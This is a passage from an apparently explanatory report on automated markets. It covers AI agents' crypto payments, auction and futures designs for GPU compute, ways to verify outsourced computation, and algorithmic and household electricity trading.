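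The tests can also mistake simple scripts for agents. A script that pays an AI model by the length of each answer passes the permissive test because its payments vary. It also passes the strict test if it runs for months and uses two models from different sellers. The figures of 0.6% and 7.5% are therefore estimates from two plausible rules, and the true share could lie outside that range.

Ling and colleagues also measured how unevenly each wallet's payments were spread over 24 hours, with zero meaning a constant rate. The median was 0.08 for wallets in the fictitious category and 0.79 for wallets that bought from advertised services outside any known cluster. The second group, which is more likely to be real customers, concentrated its buying in part of the day. This pattern fits a market in which people start the tasks and software makes the purchases, although a script set to run each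 morning would also produce it.

### Spending that leaves no public record

An AI agent can also pay with a company card or use a cloud account billed monthly to its owner. The totals above exclude these purchases, which could easily exceed all those made on the blockchain. Levine's examples of x402 sellers include Firecrawl, which collects web pages for a cent per query, and Freepik, which generates images. Both also take cards, and a firm whose agents use the same service every day has less reason to use x402.

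Public data may miss more of the payments made through newer schemes. MPP accepts cards, but the dataset of machine payments described in Dune's *agentic payments* covers only the MPP payments that settle on Tempo's blockchain. The dataset also labels every payment as commerce between businesses, with "high" confidence, so anyone who treats that label as proof of a sale could count payments that wallets make to themselves. MPP's volume was tiny at first in any case, at about $25,000 in its first few weeks according to Visa's *agentic payments from the ground up*.

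In October 2026, Mastercard opened its machine-payment tools to selected developers after pilots with six firms (Hunt, 2026, *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments*). Sellers in that scheme can settle many vouchers at once, so outsiders may see a total but not the individual purchases.

It is also unclear how much of the visible spending buys compute. FintecDaily reports that the largest category in Chainalysis's data is inference (running a trained AI model to get an answer), but does not give its share of the total. American wallets made 88% of those payments. The price of inference covers compute, but also the use of the model and the seller's margin. FintecDaily suggests that agents have begun renting GPUs by the hour as well, since payments above $1 made up 95% of the value by early 2026. This is weak evidence, because one cannot tell from a payment's size what it bought,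 and more than half of the value in the period that Ling and colleagues studied was fictitious.

The bounds on independent trade limit how much computing time agents could have bought through x402 on Base. If all of it had been spent on GPU-hours at $3 each, the upper bound of $20.3 million would have kept about 1,000 GPUs running for the 280 days, and the lower bound of $187,861 would have kept nine running.

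## How computing time is priced and sold

Computing time cannot be stored, so an hour that a graphics processor sits idle is lost, according to Axios' *Wall Street wants to trade AI compute like oil* (2026). An owner with spare processors gains from any price that covers the extra electricity, while a buyer with a deadline may pay several times the usual rate. The price can therefore change a lot within a day, which favours buyers whose software tracks it constantly.

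GPU-hours also vary in quality between older AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, and newer ones, such as its B200. Even clusters of identical chips can have very different storage and network links. *Design Your Own Compute Market (SF Compute)*, an informal exercise on how to run such a market, says that roughly 10–20% of nodes (servers, typically with eight GPUs each) die during initial testing and about 10% a year after that. At the later rate, a month-long job on 1,000 nodes would have about eight failures, and any of them could halt the whole job if the seller has no spares.

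Jobs billed at the same hourly rate can use a GPU's arithmetic units, memory and data links in very different amounts. *Agora* (2025) found differences of up to 45 times in the use of individual resources, and proposes charging for measured use instead of time. But a typical provider with a fixed set of customers would lose revenue by switching, so providers will probably keep charging by the hour.

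### Three jobs and no workable price

Large jobs need many processors at once, and the double auction described earlier works badly for them. In this example, 100 GPUs are free for one hour, and each of three jobs is worthless unless it gets every GPU it needs.

| Job | GPUs needed | Value | Value per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | $180 | $3.00 |
| B | 60 | $150 | $2.50 |
| C | 40 | $80 | $2.00 |

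A and C together use all 100 GPUs and are worth $260. B and C would be worth $230, and A and B together need more than 100 GPUs. Yet no single price per GPU-hour makes A and C buy while B stays out, because C buys only at $2 or less and B buys at any price up to $2.50.

| Price per GPU-hour | Who wants to buy | GPUs wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $2.00 | A, B and C | 160 |
| $2.01 to $2.50 | A and B | 120 |
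| $2.51 to $3.00 | A | 60 |

This happens because B can't run on fewer GPUs than it requests. If B could run on 40 GPUs and still produce two-thirds of its value, A and B would use the whole machine at a price of $2.50 and together produce $280 of value.

A combinatorial auction doesn't set a single price. Each bidder names a whole package and what it would pay, and the auctioneer picks the set of bids with the highest total value. In *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, Salmon (2025) gives the example of a bidder who would prefer B200s but accept more hours on H100s for slightly less money. Salmon argues that such a market has become possible only now that AI agents can turn a plain-English description of a project into a detailed bid. That seems too strong, since telecoms companies were bidding for packages of radio spectrum long before, but having agents write the bids would spare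 buyers a lot of work.

Finding the best set of bids gets difficult as the number of jobs grows. Each extra job doubles the number of combinations, so 40 jobs have more than a trillion. Good algorithms skip most of them, but *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility* (2025) notes that matching jobs to machines under such constraints is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In its design, the posted price rises with the ratio of jobs to available suppliers, and a separate step assigns jobs to machines. This is fast, but the bidders for all three jobs above would accept a posted price of $2, so the price alone couldn't show that A is worth more than B.

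### Charging each winner for what the others lose

Once the auctioneer has chosen A and C, it has to decide what they pay. If they pay what they bid, both have a reason to bid low. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, named after three economists, instead charges each winner the loss it causes the other bidders:

- Without A, the best combination would be B and C, worth $230. With A, the others get only C's $80. A pays the difference, $150.
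- Without C, the best choice would be A alone, worth $180. With C, A still gets its $180. C pays nothing.

A's bill depends only on the bids of B and C. By bidding less than the GPUs are worth to it, A can't reduce its bill and might lose the GPUs, so it may as well bid honestly.

However, the seller collects $150 for work worth $260 and gives away 40 GPU-hours, because no other bidder could have used them. With a minimum price of 50 cents per GPU-hour, C would pay $20 for them and A would still pay $150. The rule also produces no market price that others could use for planning, since A pays $2.50 per GPU-hour and C pays far less for the same hardware in the same hour.

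Cheating is a more serious problem. An auctioneer who alone sees the bids could invent a $179 bid for 60 GPUs, which would raise A's bill to $179 without driving A away. Buyers can cheat too. Suppose one job needs all 100 GPUs and is worth $200, while a rival firm has two jobs that each need 50 GPUs and are worth $60. The large job should win, but the firm can open two accounts and bid $200 from each, for a total of $400. If either account left, the best remaining use would be worth $200, which the other account already gets. Neither account appears to reduce the value other bidders receive, so both win and pay nothing.

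Lawrence Ausubel and Paul Milgrom described this weakness and several related ones in 2006. The weakness matters more when the bidders are programs, which can create accounts almost for free. Exploiting it takes only two accounts, and the operator described in the previous section ran 337 payment wallets. A market of AI agents that used this rule would need to know who owns each account.

### Markets inside one organisation

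An organisation that allocates its own computers knows its users and can give them artificial money. In 1968, Ivan Sutherland described an early case in which users of a shared PDP-1 at Harvard bid for time slots in an invented currency. More important projects received more of the currency. Sutherland reported that the price moved with demand and that the auction avoided the periodic swings in use that often come with monthly time allotments. His account covers one laboratory without a controlled comparison, and people made all the bids.

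In Spawn, a system that Carl Waldspurger and colleagues at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre described in 1992, programs bid for slices of processor time on idle workstations. The auctions used the second-price rule that Miller and Drexler had proposed in 1988. The test jobs were simulations that could split into many independent parts, each with a share of the budget. Jobs received processor time roughly in proportion to their funding, though prices fluctuated. These jobs suited the market unusually well because they could run in small parts, which avoided B's problem of needing 60 processors or none.

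Google's experiment, which Murray Stokely and colleagues reported in 2009, allocated long-term quotas. Engineering teams bid for bundles of resources in particular clusters, and a simulated auction raised prices until demand fit within supply. Google set higher starting prices in crowded clusters to encourage teams to move to emptier ones. Some did, while others paid large premiums to stay because reconfiguring their software would have cost more. Prices can reveal such costs, which a central planner would struggle to estimate.

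Google now runs a faster market for AI chips. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that allocates several hundred thousand chips, a double-digit percentage of the company's machine-learning fleet, to teams that train models. Company administrators give each business unit a weight, and each unit gives its teams credits, which an automated program turns into bids. About once a minute, software sets a price for each type of chip to balance supply and demand, and decides how many chips each team gets. A team can lose its chips at short notice, which training jobs tolerate better than services that answer customers.

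People used to negotiate these allocations every quarter or half-year. Sivan and colleagues say that credits make the administrators' job easier, because they can give one team more credits without taking any from another. But chips are still limited, so if one team's credits double, its higher bids push up prices and everyone else's credits buy less. Credits may appeal to administrators largely because they no longer have to say whose chips they are taking.

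Quota Marketplace shows that software can trade compute every minute on a very large scale. This trade is at the first degree of autonomy, and teams can still decide to hold a job back when the published price is too high. It doesn't show that strangers could trade this way, because Google owns the chips and employs the bidders, so nobody has to worry about payment or delivery.

### Spot prices, order books and reverse auctions

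On the open market, the oldest automated design still in use is the cloud provider's spot price, a discounted rate for spare machines that the provider can take back at short notice. Amazon introduced it in 2009 and let customers bid. In 2011, Orna Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues studied the price history and concluded that Amazon usually generated the prices itself, within a narrow range, instead of deriving them from the bids. Amazon dropped the bidding in 2017 and now sets the price alone, adjusting it gradually according to longer-term supply and demand. Software can buy this capacity at any time, and Amazon gives two minutes' warning before taking a machine back.

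An order book is closer to a double auction. Buyers and sellers post offers at any time, and a trade happens when two offers match. SF Compute, a San Francisco company, runs such a market and some of the GPU clusters behind it. Orders can range from one node for an hour to thousands of nodes for several years. With a one-line command, a buyer can bid up to $2.50 per GPU-hour for eight H100s for an hour, for a maximum total of $20. The order may go unfilled, and the buyer gets no GPUs until it fills. In May 2026, the company's home page listed an average price of $2.06 per GPU-hour.

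SF Compute's *How the market works* explains that each block of GPUs and hours has its own price. A seller might charge less per GPU-hour for 128 H100s for a month than for 16 of them for an hour. This avoids the need for a single price, but the order in which buyers arrive still matters. If B in the example above comes first and takes 60 GPUs, only 40 are left for A. Resale can fix this, because both gain if A buys B's block for between $150 and $180. SF Compute lets buyers resell GPU time they no longer need, which may improve efficiency more than a cleverer auction would.

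In a reverse auction, the buyer describes a job and sellers compete to offer the lowest price. Akash uses this method. It is a decentralised network where independent owners rent out machines and a blockchain records the deals. The buyer can choose any offer, not just the cheapest. In August 2026, Fluence (2026) announced competitive bidding for reserved GPU clusters, alongside its existing on-demand rental service.

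Marketplaces for independently owned machines can be small enough for one group of buyers to move prices. Vast.ai, one of the better known, had about 2,000 machines in its budget tier when miners of the cryptocurrency Pearl began renting them. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) estimates that the miners took 740 machines. The share of machines in use rose from 57% to 94%, and the median price rose by 38%. Renting 740 machines at the earlier price of about 15 cents an hour each would have cost only about $2,700 a day.

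Mining may have caused only part of the increase. Rents for data-centre GPUs, which miners used less, rose by about 15% over the same period, so the paper attributes the remaining 23 percentage points to Pearl. This assumes that rents for the two kinds of GPU would otherwise have risen equally, which is plausible because prices had been stable for the previous six months. A researcher's monthly bill for 100 GPU-hours rose from $15 to $21.

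### Long contracts, price indices and futures

Most of the money spent on computing time changes hands outside marketplaces such as Vast.ai. According to Salmon, an AI company that needs a lot of compute usually has an executive call a cloud provider for a price. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of derivatives, says in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) that its preliminary understanding is that private two-party agreements carry most of the market's value. It cites an estimate by Federico Bandi that the AI computing equipment installed by the end of 2025 provides services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. By comparison, Vast.ai's whole budget tier would earn about $2.6 million a year at 15 cents an hour, even with every machine in constant use.

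A long contract protects the buyer from rising prices but can leave it paying for processors it no longer needs. A futures contract can offer similar protection without a commitment to rent processors. CME Group, which runs large derivatives exchanges in Chicago, wants to list futures on the rental prices of H100s and B200s. CME Group (2026) says each contract represents a month's rent for one chip, or 730 GPU-hours according to EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026). The contracts would settle in cash rather than computing time.

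A company that expects to rent ten H100s next March could buy ten of these contracts at $2.20 per GPU-hour. If the index stands at $3.00 when they settle, the company receives 80 cents for each of 7,300 GPU-hours, or $5,840, toward its higher rent. The payout follows the index, so if the company's own provider has raised its price by $1.20 per GPU-hour, the extra rent is $8,760 and the company must cover the remaining $2,920 itself. The futures also don't help the company get rid of processors it reserved but doesn't need. Jasper Zhang, who runs the compute company Hyperbolic, makes this argument in proposing a resale market for unused reservations.

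The futures are not trading yet. CME planned to start on 5 October 2026, but the CFTC extended its review in September, according to The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. In November CME agreed to wait at least another 60 days, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times and The Information. CME's condition was that no other regulated exchange could list a similar contract in the meantime. Trading could begin in early 2027 at the earliest.

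CME's rivals include Intercontinental Exchange and Architect, each with a different price benchmark (Chmiel, 2026, *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*). Nodal Exchange, another rival, has a plan with the index company Compute Desk, and as of mid-November Nodal and Architect were still seeking approval (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*). CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, has complained that the prediction market Kalshi already offers something similar while CME's contracts face a long review (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

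The CFTC's main worry is that the index could be manipulated. If most deals are private, an index has to rely on posted prices or small public markets. A large provider could then move it by changing a posted rate, and a trader could move it by renting GPUs. Someone holding 10,000 contracts gains $730,000 if the index rises by 10 cents, while overpaying by $1 an hour for 1,000 GPUs for a week costs $168,000. Whether that purchase would move the index by 10 cents depends on how many other deals the index includes, which the CFTC is trying to find out. Andrawes Bahou, the head of Compute Desk, told the regulator that indices built on short-term rentals would probably attract manipulation. He sells a competing index, but the Pearl episode supports his claim. There is also a possible conflict of interest, because the trading firm DRW plans to trade the contracts and backs Silicon Data, which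 publishes CME's index.

An index also needs a unit. Silicon Data counts one H100 running for an hour at a standard numerical precision as one unit and converts other chips with fixed coefficients, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). The Chinese company DataCanvas defines its unit as an hour at 312 trillion operations a second, and some computing centres already bill by it. *Agora*'s finding suggests that fixed conversions will be wrong for many jobs, because a job that spends most of its time waiting for memory gains little from a chip with faster arithmetic.

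Chips also become obsolete quickly. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts the interval between generations at 18 to 24 months, and CME wants to let traders take positions up to three years ahead. A contract on the H100 can still settle in cash at the end of those three years, but by then few buyers may care what an H100 costs.

### Where software can buy without help

The table covers the main ways to buy compute or to fix its price in advance. "Live" means that customers can use the service.

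| Route | State in late 2026 | What a person or company has to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud spot capacity | Live | Open an account and supply a means of payment |
| SF Compute's order book | Live | Set up a log-in; scripts can then buy and resell |
| Akash's reverse auction | Live | Fund a crypto wallet |
| Google's Quota Marketplace | Live, inside Google only | Set weights and credits |
| Combinatorial auction | Announced in July 2025 by Auctionomics and OneChronos | Describe the job and the budget |
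| CME futures | Awaiting review | Open an account with a broker, which must identify its customer |

Software can do everything after the first step in all the live markets, so machine-to-machine trade in compute is already possible at the first degree and, with a capable AI agent, at the second. Akash comes closest to letting software open its own account, because a program can create a wallet without giving a name, but somebody still has to put the first money into it. The largest deals remain the least automated, since a contract for thousands of GPUs over several years involves lenders and lawyers, and delivery takes long enough that a few weeks of negotiation hardly matter.

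### How a buyer checks that the work was done

A buyer who rents a whole machine can log in, identify the chip and run a speed test. When a buyer instead sends a job to a stranger, the provider could run a smaller, cheaper AI model than the buyer paid for, or invent the answer. The buyer can't detect this without redoing the work.

One way to check a provider's work is to repeat it. In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), the buyer sends the same job to several providers and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, a referee finds the first step where the calculations diverge and repeats only that step. The buyer gets the right answer as long as at least one provider is honest, but pays at least twice for the work. An owner who secretly runs all the chosen providers can still cheat.

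The method also requires honest machines to produce identical results, which GPUs often don't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different GPUs use different orders. Arun and colleagues' software uses the same order on every GPU so that an honest provider isn't mistaken for a cheat.

Verifiers can reduce computation by checking only a sample of the work. In the system behind *INTELLECT-2* (2025), an AI model that contributors around the world helped to train, providers send the text they generate with a compact record of their calculations. A verifier can check this record up to 100 times faster than the provider produced the text, partly because a model writes one word-piece at a time but can process a finished text all at once. Providers don't know which batches the verifier will check, and they lose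 rewards if it finds an invalid one.

Random checks work only if a cheat has enough to lose, which is why some networks require a deposit. Consider a provider that receives $3 for a job that costs $2 to run, so its honest profit is $1. A cheat spends nothing, and if the buyer checks one job in 100, it keeps the $3 with a probability of 99%. If a cheat who is caught forfeits both the payment and a deposit *D*, the expected profit from cheating is

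0.99 × $3 − 0.01 × *D* = $2.97 − 0.01*D*

The deposit must be more than $197, about 66 times the price of the job, before a provider would expect to earn less by cheating than the $1 it would earn by doing the work. The deposit also has to grow with the number of jobs. A provider that runs 50 jobs at once against a single $197 deposit would expect to earn about $71 by cheating on all of them, compared with $50 by doing the work. Large deposits keep out small providers, including AI agents that have just begun to earn money.

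*Trust, but verify* (2025) favours deposits on the grounds that cryptographic proofs are too slow. In principle, a provider can attach a mathematical proof that it ran the right calculation, and the buyer can check the proof without trusting anyone. But the paper cites a test in which fast GPUs needed 13 minutes to prove a single run of a small language model. *Game of Coding* (2026) likewise says that a proof can take more computation than the calculation itself, even for moderately sized calculations.

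Attested hardware is faster. The processor runs the job in a protected area and signs the result with a key built in by its manufacturer, so anyone can verify which program produced the answer. Allen and colleagues call this highly efficient but say it still requires trust in whoever operates the machine. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which a person with physical access to the machine extracts such signing keys using equipment that costs less than $1,000. The risk is greater with an anonymous provider on a decentralised network, which keeps the machine at home and has much less reputation to lose than a large cloud company.

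## How electricity is traded by machines

A buyer of electricity can easily check delivery, because a meter counts every kilowatt-hour. Getting the power to the buyer is harder. Grids store very little energy, so power stations must produce as much as customers use at every moment. If they fall short, the frequency of the current drops, and a large enough drop can black out a region. Each line can also carry only so much power before it overheats.

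Two programs that agree on a sale of electricity can't control which route the power takes, because current spreads over every available path. Suppose identical lines join three towns in a triangle, and a power station in the first town sells to a factory in the second. About two-thirds of the power takes the direct line, and one-third goes through the third town, which has no part in the deal. PJM runs the grid and the wholesale market in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC. Because power spreads this way, PJM bases its prices on the actual flow of energy and not on the path in a contract, according to slides in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *LMP Characteristics*.

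### Two towns and a 50 MW line

Power stations in Upton sell electricity for $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Nearby Downton uses 80 megawatts (MW), or 80 MWh every hour. The line between the towns can carry only 50 MW, so Downton's own power station, which charges $90 per MWh, has to supply the other 30 MW. Any additional MWh for Downton must also come from its own station, so the price there is $90. An additional MWh in Upton costs $20, so the price there is $20.

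Suppose a program for a Downton data centre agrees to buy 10 MW from a program for an Upton power station at $25 per MWh. The line is still full, so the data centre pays the grid operator Downton's price of $90 per MWh, and the power station receives Upton's price of $20. If the data centre pays the station another $5 to make up the agreed price, its power costs $95 per MWh. If the station instead pays the data centre $65 to bring its cost down to $25, the station loses $45 per MWh, before production costs. The programs can agree on who bears the $70 difference between the two towns' prices, but they can't remove it.

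Each hour, the operator takes in more than it pays out:

| | MWh | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downton's customers pay | 80 | $90 | $7,200 |
| Upton's power stations receive | 50 | $20 | $1,000 |
| Downton's power station receives | 30 | $90 | $2,700 |
| Operator has left | | | $3,500 |

The $3,500 is the price difference on the 50 MWh that crossed the line. US operators pass most of this money to holders of financial transmission rights, which are contracts that pay out the price difference between two places. With 10 MW of these rights, the data centre would get back $70 per MWh, bringing its net price down to $25. But it would have to buy the rights first, and their price reflects the difference traders expect.

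### How the operator computes the prices

The operator looks for the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading a line. For the two towns, with *x* as the power from Upton and *y* as the power from Downton's own station, the problem is to

minimise 20*x* + 90*y*, where *x* + *y* = 80 and *x* ≤ 50.

The answer is *x* = 50 and *y* = 30, at a cost of $3,700 an hour. If Downton's demand rises to 81 MW, the cost rises to $3,790, and the extra $90 is the price in Downton. Hedman (2025) defines this "locational marginal price" as the operator's cost of delivering one additional MW to a place. When no line is full, the price is the same everywhere, apart from differences caused by energy lost in transmission. In Hedman's simplest example, a line with unlimited capacity joins two generators, one offering power at $50 and the other at $60. The cheaper one serves all 100 MW of demand, so the price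 is $50 at both ends.

A real grid operator solves this problem for thousands of locations. According to the US energy regulator FERC, each price has three parts: the cost of producing the next unit, the energy lost on the lines, and congestion. ISO New England calculates its prices every five minutes. Software already determines which power stations run and what everyone pays, under rules that people wrote and regulators approved.

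Most of Europe instead sets one price for a whole zone, often an entire country. Two programs in the same zone can trade as if the lines between them had no limit. If the resulting flows would overload a line, the grid operator pays some power stations to produce less and others to produce more, and customers pay for this through network charges. Zones make trading simpler for software, but the zone's price doesn't include the cost of the congestion that trades within it cause.

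### Why the operator stays in the trade

An operator that pools the output of hundreds of sellers cannot trace whose electricity reached which buyer. PJM (2019) gives this as a reason for having a central counterparty, a company that buys from every seller and sells to every buyer. PJM Settlement, a separate entity, has had this role since January 2011, according to Mondaq (2010). It isn't a party to private contracts such as the $25 deal above, but the data centre and the power station in that deal would still settle their actual use and output with it. On European exchanges, a clearing bank has the same role.

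When electricity is traded through a central counterparty, a trading program doesn't need to know who is on the other side or whether they will pay, as software does when it buys data or rents a stranger's processor. The central counterparty still has to know who the traders are and whether they can pay, because the other members bear the losses if one can't. GreenHat Energy, a small firm that speculated in PJM's transmission rights, defaulted in 2018 and cost the other members about $180 million.

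PJM already had rules against this kind of loss, including minimum criteria for taking part in the market and limits on unsecured credit, which FERC (2011) had reviewed. The GreenHat default shows that collateral rules can fail even when people run the trading firm. The rules also keep out an AI agent that has only a crypto wallet, because a company has to register, post collateral and accept liability for any losses before its software can place an order.

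### How much of the trading is automated

Automated trading on EPEX SPOT, one of Europe's largest power exchanges, began in 2012. By 2018 it accounted for about a third of the exchange's volume, according to *Global wind turbine makers boost Denmark's renewable energy sector* (2019), a Reuters story in Gulf Today. The share rose from 44% in 2020 to 70% in 2024, according to *REMIT Quarterly* (2026), a report by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, citing the Financial Times. FIA, a derivatives trade association, reports that market participants estimate the share at about 50% in continuous intraday trading across Europe, where power is sold for delivery later the same day.

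These figures don't directly measure how much of the trade is machine-to-machine, with software deciding on both sides. Every MWh traded has a buy order and a sell order. If software placed 70% of these orders by volume, people placed the other 30%. If those people traded only with software, they were on one side of 60% of the volume, and the remaining 40% was machine-to-machine. If they traded only with each other, the machine-to-machine share was 70%, the highest possible. At the 2020 share of 44%, there may have been no machine-to-machine trade at all. But if the 70% counts every trade with software on at least one side, the machine-to-machine share could be much lower than 40%.

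Exchange trading for prompt delivery is also a small part of all power trading. EEX Group (2026), which owns EPEX SPOT, reports that its European spot markets traded 917.5 terawatt-hours in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a million MWh), while its European power derivatives markets traded 9,330. Derivatives let companies fix the price of power months or years ahead, and the same MWh can change hands several times before delivery, which inflates the derivatives figure. S&P Global (2023) described trading in this forward market as still done by people. A person may therefore still make the decisions on at least one side of most deals by volume, though automation may have spread since 2023.

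Official registers are a poor guide to how many firms trade energy by algorithm. Of 21,169 firms registered to trade energy in the EU, only 671 have declared that they use algorithms, and ACER thinks many more should have. The number of undeclared users is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because most registered firms rarely trade at short notice. ACER counted 1,655 firms active in intraday electricity in the first quarter of 2026, and 671 is about 40% of that number, although some of the 671 may trade only gas. From October 2027, trade reports will have to identify the algorithm behind each order, which should give regulators a direct count.

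### The traders and their programs

Electricity trading is automated mainly because there are so many products to trade. A Dutch trader can buy or sell power for every hour, half-hour and quarter-hour of the day, which makes 168 products for each day of delivery. If a wind farm has sold 100 MWh for one afternoon hour and a new forecast cuts its expected output to 85 MWh, it has to buy 15 MWh before delivery or pay the grid operator for the shortfall. Wind and sun forecasts change many times a day, and each change can affect dozens of products.

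*Algorithmic Trading in Wholesale Energy Markets* (2024), a study by the Dutch competition and energy regulator ACM, distinguishes three types of program by how much they decide. With an execution algorithm, a person decides to buy 15 MWh, for example, and the program splits the purchase into small orders to avoid pushing up the price. A signal generator recommends a trade, which a person or another program can carry out. A trading algorithm decides for itself whether to place an order. Twelve firms in ACM's survey used or were developing algorithms for power, and about nine of them reported each type. Only about a fifth of the firms ACM contacted replied, so these numbers may not represent the whole market.

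Some of the largest users own no power plants and supply no customers. One exchange told ACM that firms without physical assets accounted for about half of its intraday volume, or about 30% when the day-ahead auction is included. These firms profit from price differences between places, times or exchanges, or by offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one.

Many of these firms are Danish. Central European Times reports that Danish energy firms' combined revenues rose from €120 million in 2020 to €5 billion in 2022. Europe's energy crisis sent power prices to record levels in 2022, so this increase is poor evidence of how good the algorithms were. Danske Commodities says in *A new breed of tech-driven traders is conquering intraday power markets* that algorithms handle about 75% of its intraday trades, which leaves its traders more time to devise strategies.

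Most trading programs follow fixed rules. A trader might set one to sell 10 MWh whenever the price goes above €80. A more advanced program adjusts that threshold as new information arrives, and a learning system uses past data to work out which information matters. ACM's *Use of algorithmic trading on the energy market has increased strongly* says that traders still set the parameters in most cases and that self-learning programs are slowly coming into use. The surveyed firms used machine learning mainly to generate trading signals, though in the power market some also used it in programs that place orders.

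Firms are this cautious partly because they have to be able to explain their trades to a regulator. Christoph Kath, an algorithmic trader at the German energy company RWE, told en:former that his team designs algorithms whose every step it can trace, which limits the use of machine learning. The concern is reasonable, since in 2024 Spain's regulator sanctioned three firms whose bots had flooded an exchange with orders.

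Traders mostly think algorithms have improved the market. In ACM's survey, 17 of 19 respondents said algorithms make it easier to find someone to trade with, while seven expected more volatile prices. Most of these firms use algorithms themselves, so they have an interest in answering favourably. One respondent pointed out that less electricity can be available than the order book shows. For example, a buyer who sees 100 MWh on offer at €50 and takes 10 may find that the seller's program has withdrawn the rest.

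All of this trading is at the first degree of autonomy, where people set the strategy and limits and software places the orders. Often a trader only monitors the program and has a switch that stops all the firm's algorithms at once. ACM's *Energy traders reduce risks of algorithmic trading, but additional improvements are needed* found that most of the firms it checked had someone independent of the traders approve or oversee the algorithms. A better algorithm would not move this trade to the second degree, because a program has little to choose on a power exchange. Every MWh for a given hour and zone is the same, and the exchange hides who the other party is.

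### Bidding a battery

Software that trades for a battery makes money by buying power when it is cheap and selling it later at a higher price. Suppose it buys 1 MWh at €40 and storage loses 15%, leaving 0.85 MWh to sell. At €110 per MWh, the sale brings in €93.50, a profit of €53.50. The break-even selling price is about €47 per MWh. Charging and discharging also wear out the battery. If the owner estimates this wear at €10 per cycle, the profit falls to €43.50 and the break-even price rises to about €59 per MWh.

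Deciding when to sell is harder. Suppose the price at 6 p.m. is €110, and the software forecasts that the 8 p.m. price is equally likely to be €60 or €180. Selling at 6 p.m. brings in €93.50, while waiting brings in €102 on average. The software should therefore offer the power at 6 p.m. for no less than €120, the average of the two possible later prices, unless the owner has set it to avoid such risks. It has to repeat this calculation for every trading period while tracking how full the battery is. It may also compare the income from these sales with what the grid operator would pay to keep the battery in reserve.

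Tesla sells software that trades electricity stored in batteries. According to Tesla's *Autobidder*, the software covers more than 30 projects with over 8 gigawatt-hours of storage, and the company's engineers oversee its performance. Tesla advertises the system as earning money "autonomously", but it acts for the battery's owner, who keeps the revenue. Owners can also buy a guarantee of minimum annual revenue. If the software bids so badly that revenue falls below that minimum, Tesla pays the difference.

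How much people still add to such software is uncertain. In Energy-Storage.news' *Ascend Analytics on combining AI trading with human insight*, Michael Huisenga, whose company sells a competing system, expects algorithms to beat human traders on 95% of days, but thinks human input "probably" raises revenue by 5–10%. He says the company has not been able to measure this easily because every battery on its system has some human supervision. The company also sells that supervision, which is a reason to treat the estimate with care.

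The two numbers are compatible if much of the revenue comes from a few days. Suppose a battery earns €1,000 a day on 95 days and €10,000 a day on five days of extreme prices, for a total of €145,000. A trader who raises revenue by 20% only on those five days adds €10,000, or about 7% of the total.

Huisenga gives examples of this kind from Texas, some of which favor the traders and others the software. His company's models have failed to predict price spikes on winter mornings, and traders stepped in to make sure batteries were charged by 6 a.m. During Winter Storm Fern, many traders held out for higher real-time prices and passed up good day-ahead prices, which the models had predicted correctly on some of the key days. Nobody can tell from a handful of such cases whether overriding the software pays on average. A fair test would run similar batteries with and without human intervention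 for at least a year.

People still have to adapt the software when the market changes. Texas redesigned its real-time market in December 2025, and Ascend's engineers spent about nine months preparing for it, using AI tools for individual tasks. Like the trading on EPEX, battery bidding is at the first degree.

### Trade between households

The earliest of three well-known household trials was also the most automated. From 2006 to 2007, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran an electricity market on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State with 112 homes, municipal water pumps and several backup generators. Thermostats in some homes bid for electricity in a double auction every five minutes. Other homes paid fixed or time-of-day prices, for comparison.

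Each household with a bidding thermostat chose a preferred temperature and how much discomfort it would accept to save money. When the house was at the preferred temperature, the thermostat bid the recent average price, and it bid more as the house got colder. For example, it might bid 6 cents per kWh at 20°C and 8 cents at 19°C. If the auction cleared at 7 cents, the heating would run at 19°C but not at 20°C. The household could override the thermostat at any time.

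Donald Hammerstrom and colleagues reported in 2007 that the market kept demand within an artificial limit of 750 kilowatts almost all year. Peak demand fell by about 15%, and participants' bills by about 10%. The backup generators contributed to these results along with the thermostats. The researchers added up the homes' demand as if they were all on a single power line, although they were not.

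The households also did not risk their own money. The project gave each household an account, charged its electricity to that account, and let the household keep what was left. The market closed when the funded experiment ended, but it is still good evidence that simple devices at the first degree of autonomy can share a limited supply through prices.

Brooklyn Microgrid became much better known, though it involved much less trading. In April 2016, the start-up LO3 Energy arranged for residents with solar panels on President Street in Brooklyn to sell their surplus electricity to neighbours across the road, with a blockchain recording the sales. In the planned market, residents would set price limits in a phone app, and software would match them in a double auction every 15 minutes. That market would also be an example of the first degree, but people arranged the early sales as a demonstration.

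New York's rules did not let households sell electricity to neighbours as retail suppliers do, and the power still travelled over the local utility's wires. In practice, buyers paid for the right to say that their power came from a neighbour's roof. In 2019, LO3 asked the state regulator for permission to run a real pilot, but the project never became an ordinary retail market.

Quartierstrom, in the Swiss town of Walenstadt, came closer to one. For a year from early 2019, 37 households, most of them with solar panels, traded electricity through the local utility's grid. The households set the most they would pay for local solar power or the least they would accept for it, and small computers attached to their meters ran a double auction every 15 minutes. The utility bought any surplus and covered any shortfall. This was real machine-to-machine trade at the first degree, since nobody approved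 individual sales.

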